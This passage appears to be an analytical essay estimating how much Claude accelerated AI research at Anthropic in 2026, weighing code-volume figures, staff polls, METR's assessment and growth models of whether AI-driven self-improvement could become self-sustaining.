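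This is a good answer to the view that AI research depends on flashes of genius, but it doesn't remove the need for verification, and small improvements are harder to verify than large ones. Suppose a change raises a score by one point, and identical runs vary with a standard deviation of two points. For the improvement to be twice as large as the random error in the comparison, researchers need about 32 runs of each version. If the improvement is half a point, they need about 128. A 52-fold speed-up is obvious after one run. An AI that produces small improvements very quickly could therefore use most of its computing power to find out which ones are real.

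Labs can reduce this cost by using less noisy measures, and some of the most useful ones, such as how fast a kernel runs, are already precise. Anthropic's reply is convincing in these areas but weaker for changes whose effects appear only at full scale or after long use.

Anthropic also argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research judgement. People would set direction, which is a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and Claude would do the rest. But by Amdahl's law, if setting direction took 5 percent of the original time and never got faster, the overall speed-up could not exceed 20 times. At 1 percent the limit would be 100 times, and at 9 percent about 11. Any of these speed-ups would transform AI research, but progress would not keep accelerating, because a better Claude would eventually stop saving time.

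The limit would also rise if AI made more of the decisions about research direction. The survey divides this work into judging whether an idea succeeded and deciding what is worth evaluating. Better verification can help only with the first. Anthropic suspects that the second may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51 to 64 percent in the next-step test is some evidence for this, but the researcher had already chosen the problem in that test. On TASTE, where models choose between whole projects, even some of the strongest scored near chance.

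## Anthropic in 2026 and how much AI sped up AI research

Anthropic now uses Claude for much of the daily work of building new versions of Claude. Its experience therefore offers more direct evidence of how much sooner a laboratory can finish its next model with AI, which tests of separate research skills can't measure.

### What Anthropic's own figures measure

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Before the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

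The 80 percent figure measures the share of code Claude wrote, so it doesn't show how much faster research went. Claude could have written 80 percent of the code without speeding up research if the total amount of code stayed the same and engineers spent all the time they saved on checking it. The figure also counts every line equally, whether it formats a chart or changes how Claude learns.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity, not quality. Claude may use more lines than a person for the same job. Engineers also ask it for code they would never have written by hand. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic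 four years of research, because it would hardly have paid someone to spend that long on them.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to convert lines of code into research output. If researchers spent a share c of their time on coding before AI, and now produce M times as much code, the simplest version of the calculation gives

output = M^c

If c is one half, eight times as much code means 2.8 times as much research. This assumes that code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which one to test.

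Researchers who had spent half their time on coding could at most double the time they spent on everything else, however fast Claude wrote the code. If every piece of code required a fixed amount of thinking, writing and discussion, the amount of code could also at most double. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that these amounts are not fixed, as long as the extra code is worth having.

That condition may not hold. In a small METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although this estimate is very uncertain. If Claude's code is longer by the same ratio, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold. Under Kwa's more cautious model, in which AI speeds up important code less than routine code, the gain in research output is then 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's overall guess is 2.5 times from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree.

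The fourfold figure from the poll avoids one of these problems, because Anthropic asked about projects people would have worked on anyway. But it depends on how well people judge their own speed. In the same early METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Practice with better tools has probably reversed the slowdown, but it may not have made people better at judging their speed. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other things. Anthropic itself thinks the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold.

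It is also unclear what "four times as much output" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the phrase strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. A respondent who was thinking only of the number of finished scripts and charts could honestly have answered "four" without claiming such a broad speedup.

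### Code review

Anthropic says human review of code has become a new bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to spend 30 hours a week writing code, and colleagues needed five hours to review it. At the same pace, eight times as much code would take 40 hours to review, more than the engineer originally spent writing.

Claude now reviews every proposed change before engineers merge it. When Anthropic tried this reviewer on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. But if bugs increased in proportion to code and nothing else changed, eight times as much code would still lead to more than five times as many incidents (8 × 2/3 ≈ 5.3).

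Anthropic can avoid this if Claude makes fewer mistakes per line. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Claude succeeded in 76 percent of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another Claude decided which sessions counted as successes. A writer, reviewer and judge with the same training may all miss the same mistakes.

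Anthropic's employees have run into a similar limit with ideas. They now come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them. In tests of research judgement, models did worst at choosing between whole projects.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These figures measure work going into the next model. METR also looked at how fast the models themselves improved. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic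 gave it free use of its models. METR neither asked for nor received access to test unreleased models.

Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on METR's assumption about how difficulty is distributed among the benchmark tasks. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The dispute over chess ratings also arose because a steady gain on one scale can be an accelerating gain on another.

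When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration would be measurement error. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make later progress look faster. But the newest unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

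METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or three times as fast would not be surprising. How far this carries over to open-ended work is uncertain, and many of the benchmarks are nearly saturated.

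Anthropic's own estimates had been moving toward the same figure. In April it put the AI-driven gain "well short of" a doubling. According to Benzinga (2026), it still said in August that research was significantly faster but not twice as fast. Brinsa reported that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the August report was just below two, and that it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators in that version. In a separate review published with the assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought that the company's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

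METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

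METR is less cautious about bottlenecks than Anthropic had been about code review. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. METR and Anthropic can both be right, since slow code review could reduce the gain from faster coding without preventing further acceleration. But outsiders can't examine METR's reasons, because Anthropic removed the details on bottlenecks, among other things.

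Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and important intermediate measurements. It said the redactions removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check. METR could still say where a redaction mattered, and it controlled its own methods and conclusions. As a result, readers can question the 1.9, which is a published measurement, but they largely have to trust METR's judgment on the 80 percent.

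### How much R&D compute could explain

With training compute ruled out, there is still R&D compute, which is used to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to give them more R&D compute. Otherwise, researchers who have ten ideas a week, for example, might have enough compute to test only four.

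Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

speed of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Doubling labor here means that the same researchers do everything twice as fast, which is usually worth more than having twice as many of them. If labor doubles and R&D compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. If only R&D compute doubles, it becomes 1.37 times as fast, and if both double, so does the speed of progress. Reaching METR's 1.9 through labor alone requires

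1.9^(1/0.55) = 3.2

times as much labor.

Kwa's guess of 2.5 times the research output would give a speed-up of about 1.7 by this formula. The fourfold gain from the March poll would give 2.1, which conflicts with Anthropic's statement in April that the speed-up was well short of a doubling. Either the people polled overestimated their gains, or they were not describing the kind of labor the formula uses.

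If Anthropic increased R&D compute in proportion to labor, it would need only 1.9 times as much of each. Labor would contribute a factor of 1.42 and compute a factor of 1.34, or 55 and 45 percent of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent to AI's direct effect on researchers and 36 percent to the additional experiments they could run. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share below half.

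One researcher's account of trying far more experiments supports this argument, since each experiment needed machines. The argument is weakest in assuming that compute increased proportionally. Anthropic would have to buy the extra capacity in a tight market, or take it from training and paying customers. If compute became more expensive as Anthropic used more, the company would stop short of a proportional increase. METR's 80 percent would hold, for example, if R&D compute were the only other cause and had risen 1.33 times above its earlier path, while labor had risen 2.5 times. Anthropic must know roughly which scenario is closer to the truth, but outsiders can't tell from the published evidence.

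The disagreement is also partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because Claude made them easy to set up, then without Claude neither the labor nor the additional compute would have been used. By that standard, AI could be credited with the full 80 percent. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting the effect of a better Claude without more compute, because Claude can write the code for an experiment but can't supply the chips to run it.

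Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sees a different problem with the figure of 3.2 and thinks it is too low. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. AECI measures model capability, which depends on training compute as well as algorithms. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so algorithmic progress must have sped up more than overall progress did. If compute and algorithms each originally supplied half of the growth, making the total grow 1.9 times as fast requires algorithms to improve 2.8 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9).

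| Overall speed-up | Labor needed with no extra R&D compute | Labor needed if it rises together with R&D compute | Labor needed with no extra R&D compute, if algorithms supplied half of the original growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 3.2 times | 1.9 times | 6.5 times |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 6.5 times | 2.8 times | 16 times |

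Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times the labor, and perhaps ten times by now. Cotra notes that this fits informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that internal models made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated those polls, in which people voted with emoji on Slack, as very loose evidence. If METR's 1.4 is right and Anthropic added R&D compute in proportion, researchers might be less than twice as fast. The published data don't rule out either end of this range.

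### One speed-up or a loop that sustains itself

Even a tenfold gain in labor could be a single jump, like the one a new compiler gets from compiling itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), two METR researchers and seven other economists ask whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration" rather than a single jump. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because its definitions vary so much. In a note for METR, the two researchers write that the most uncertain link in the feedback is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

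The growth model that Ord uses makes the condition explicit. Dividing its equation by A, the level of the technology, gives the percentage rate of progress:

(1/A) × dA/dt = δL^λ A^(−β)

As before, λ is the return to added research labor, L, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose L triples once and then stays the same. The rate of progress jumps, but each improvement in A makes the next one harder. With β at 0.8, a 1.9-fold speed-up would be gone, and progress back at its old percentage rate, after A had grown a little more than twofold. A would still have reached that level much sooner than it would have without the added labor.

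If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A also doubles L. The exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β, so A's percentage growth rate rises only if λ exceeds β. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 can serve as λ if R&D compute stays fixed. This value is generous when the extra labor is more copies of an AI, because copies may repeat one another's work. If R&D compute doubles as well, the combined return to both inputs is 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.

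The table shows how the percentage rate of progress changes each time A doubles.

| β | Labor and R&D compute both fixed | AI labor doubles, R&D compute fixed | AI labor and R&D compute both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | falls 24% | rises 11% | rises 52% |
| 0.8 | falls 43% | falls 16% | rises 15% |
| 1.2 | falls 56% | falls 36% | falls 13% |

The middle row is close to the software estimate that Forethought cites, which is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research input. This corresponds to a β of 0.83 if research input means labor and compute together. At that value, AI that improves itself on a fixed set of chips slows down in percentage terms, but it speeds up if its owner keeps adding chips. The estimate is so uncertain that any of the three rows could be right.

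Tadepalli's point about R&D compute affects how easily the 2026 gain can be repeated, as well as how credit for it is divided. If much of the gain came from running more experiments, repeating it will take still more machines. Revenue from a better Claude can help pay for them. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a wider loop in which better models bring in more revenue and revenue buys more compute, and notes that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But the money can only buy chips that factories have made, so this loop is slower than one that runs entirely in software.

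A growing supply of compute from outside the feedback loop can also keep progress exponential when the feedback is weak. Kwa estimates that compute triples every year, which multiplies research input by 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 a year even if labor doesn't change. Steady exponential progress would then be no better evidence of strong feedback than Moore's law, which held while chip companies kept hiring more engineers.

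Cotra argues that the acceleration has already lasted too long to be a single jump. Hiring and growing compute used to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labor has to grow faster than before just to maintain the new pace, and hiring can't provide that. If so, AI's contribution must have increased during the year. This is a good argument if progress stayed at 1.9 times its old rate throughout that period. It is less persuasive if the true figure is 1.4, or if R&D compute grew faster than usual. Cotra also warns that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but that would require each turn of the loop to be faster than the last, which is a stronger condition than maintaining the pace.

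The economists discuss several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data, experiments or computing power for training and running models. AI could also become much better at R&D without becoming equally capable at other things. They don't think the evidence for any of these is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### When a better model arrives

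In his perturbation test, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if Anthropic received a better Claude tomorrow and nothing else changed. METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 came close to running this test for individuals working on one task. For the company as a whole, the closest case was the arrival of Mythos Preview in early 2026. Kwa notes that Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when staff probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times its old level in the next quarter, when they had Mythos Preview.

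By Kwa's square-root rule, this implies a 1.5-fold increase in research output per person (√(5.8/2.5) = 1.52). Greenblatt's formula then suggests that one new model may have made research about 26 percent faster with R&D compute unchanged (1.52^0.55 = 1.26), or up to 52 percent faster if Anthropic added R&D compute in proportion. This estimate is rough because the company changed in other ways during those months and people were also learning to give agents longer tasks. But the estimated gain is far larger than Yudkowsky expected Intel's engineers to get from computers ten years ahead of their time, and the next Claude got no comparable benefit from Claude's compiler.

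The rising difficulty of finding new ideas can offset a speed-up of this size. If the improvements behind each new model make the next set 20 percent slower to find, a 25 percent gain only keeps research at the same pace (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). If the next set is 10 percent slower to find, research speeds up by about an eighth with each model. At 30 percent, research slows by about an eighth with each model, even though every model is a better researcher than the last.

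A self-improvement loop also requires faster research to produce better models. If Mythos Preview was better than Opus mainly because Anthropic trained it with more computing power, its arrival would show that better models speed up research, but not that faster research produced the better model. METR's finding about training compute makes extra computing power less likely to be the main explanation for the whole year's improvement, though it doesn't settle the question for any one model.

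Measuring the loop over several turns would require the date each model became available inside Anthropic, the rate of algorithmic progress before and after that date, and the amount of R&D compute in use. METR saw internal release dates and estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted the estimates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their R&D AI performs and how they allocate their compute, and gives a first snapshot for Anthropic. Figures like these for three or four successive models could show whether each model speeds up progress more than the last, after accounting for added compute.
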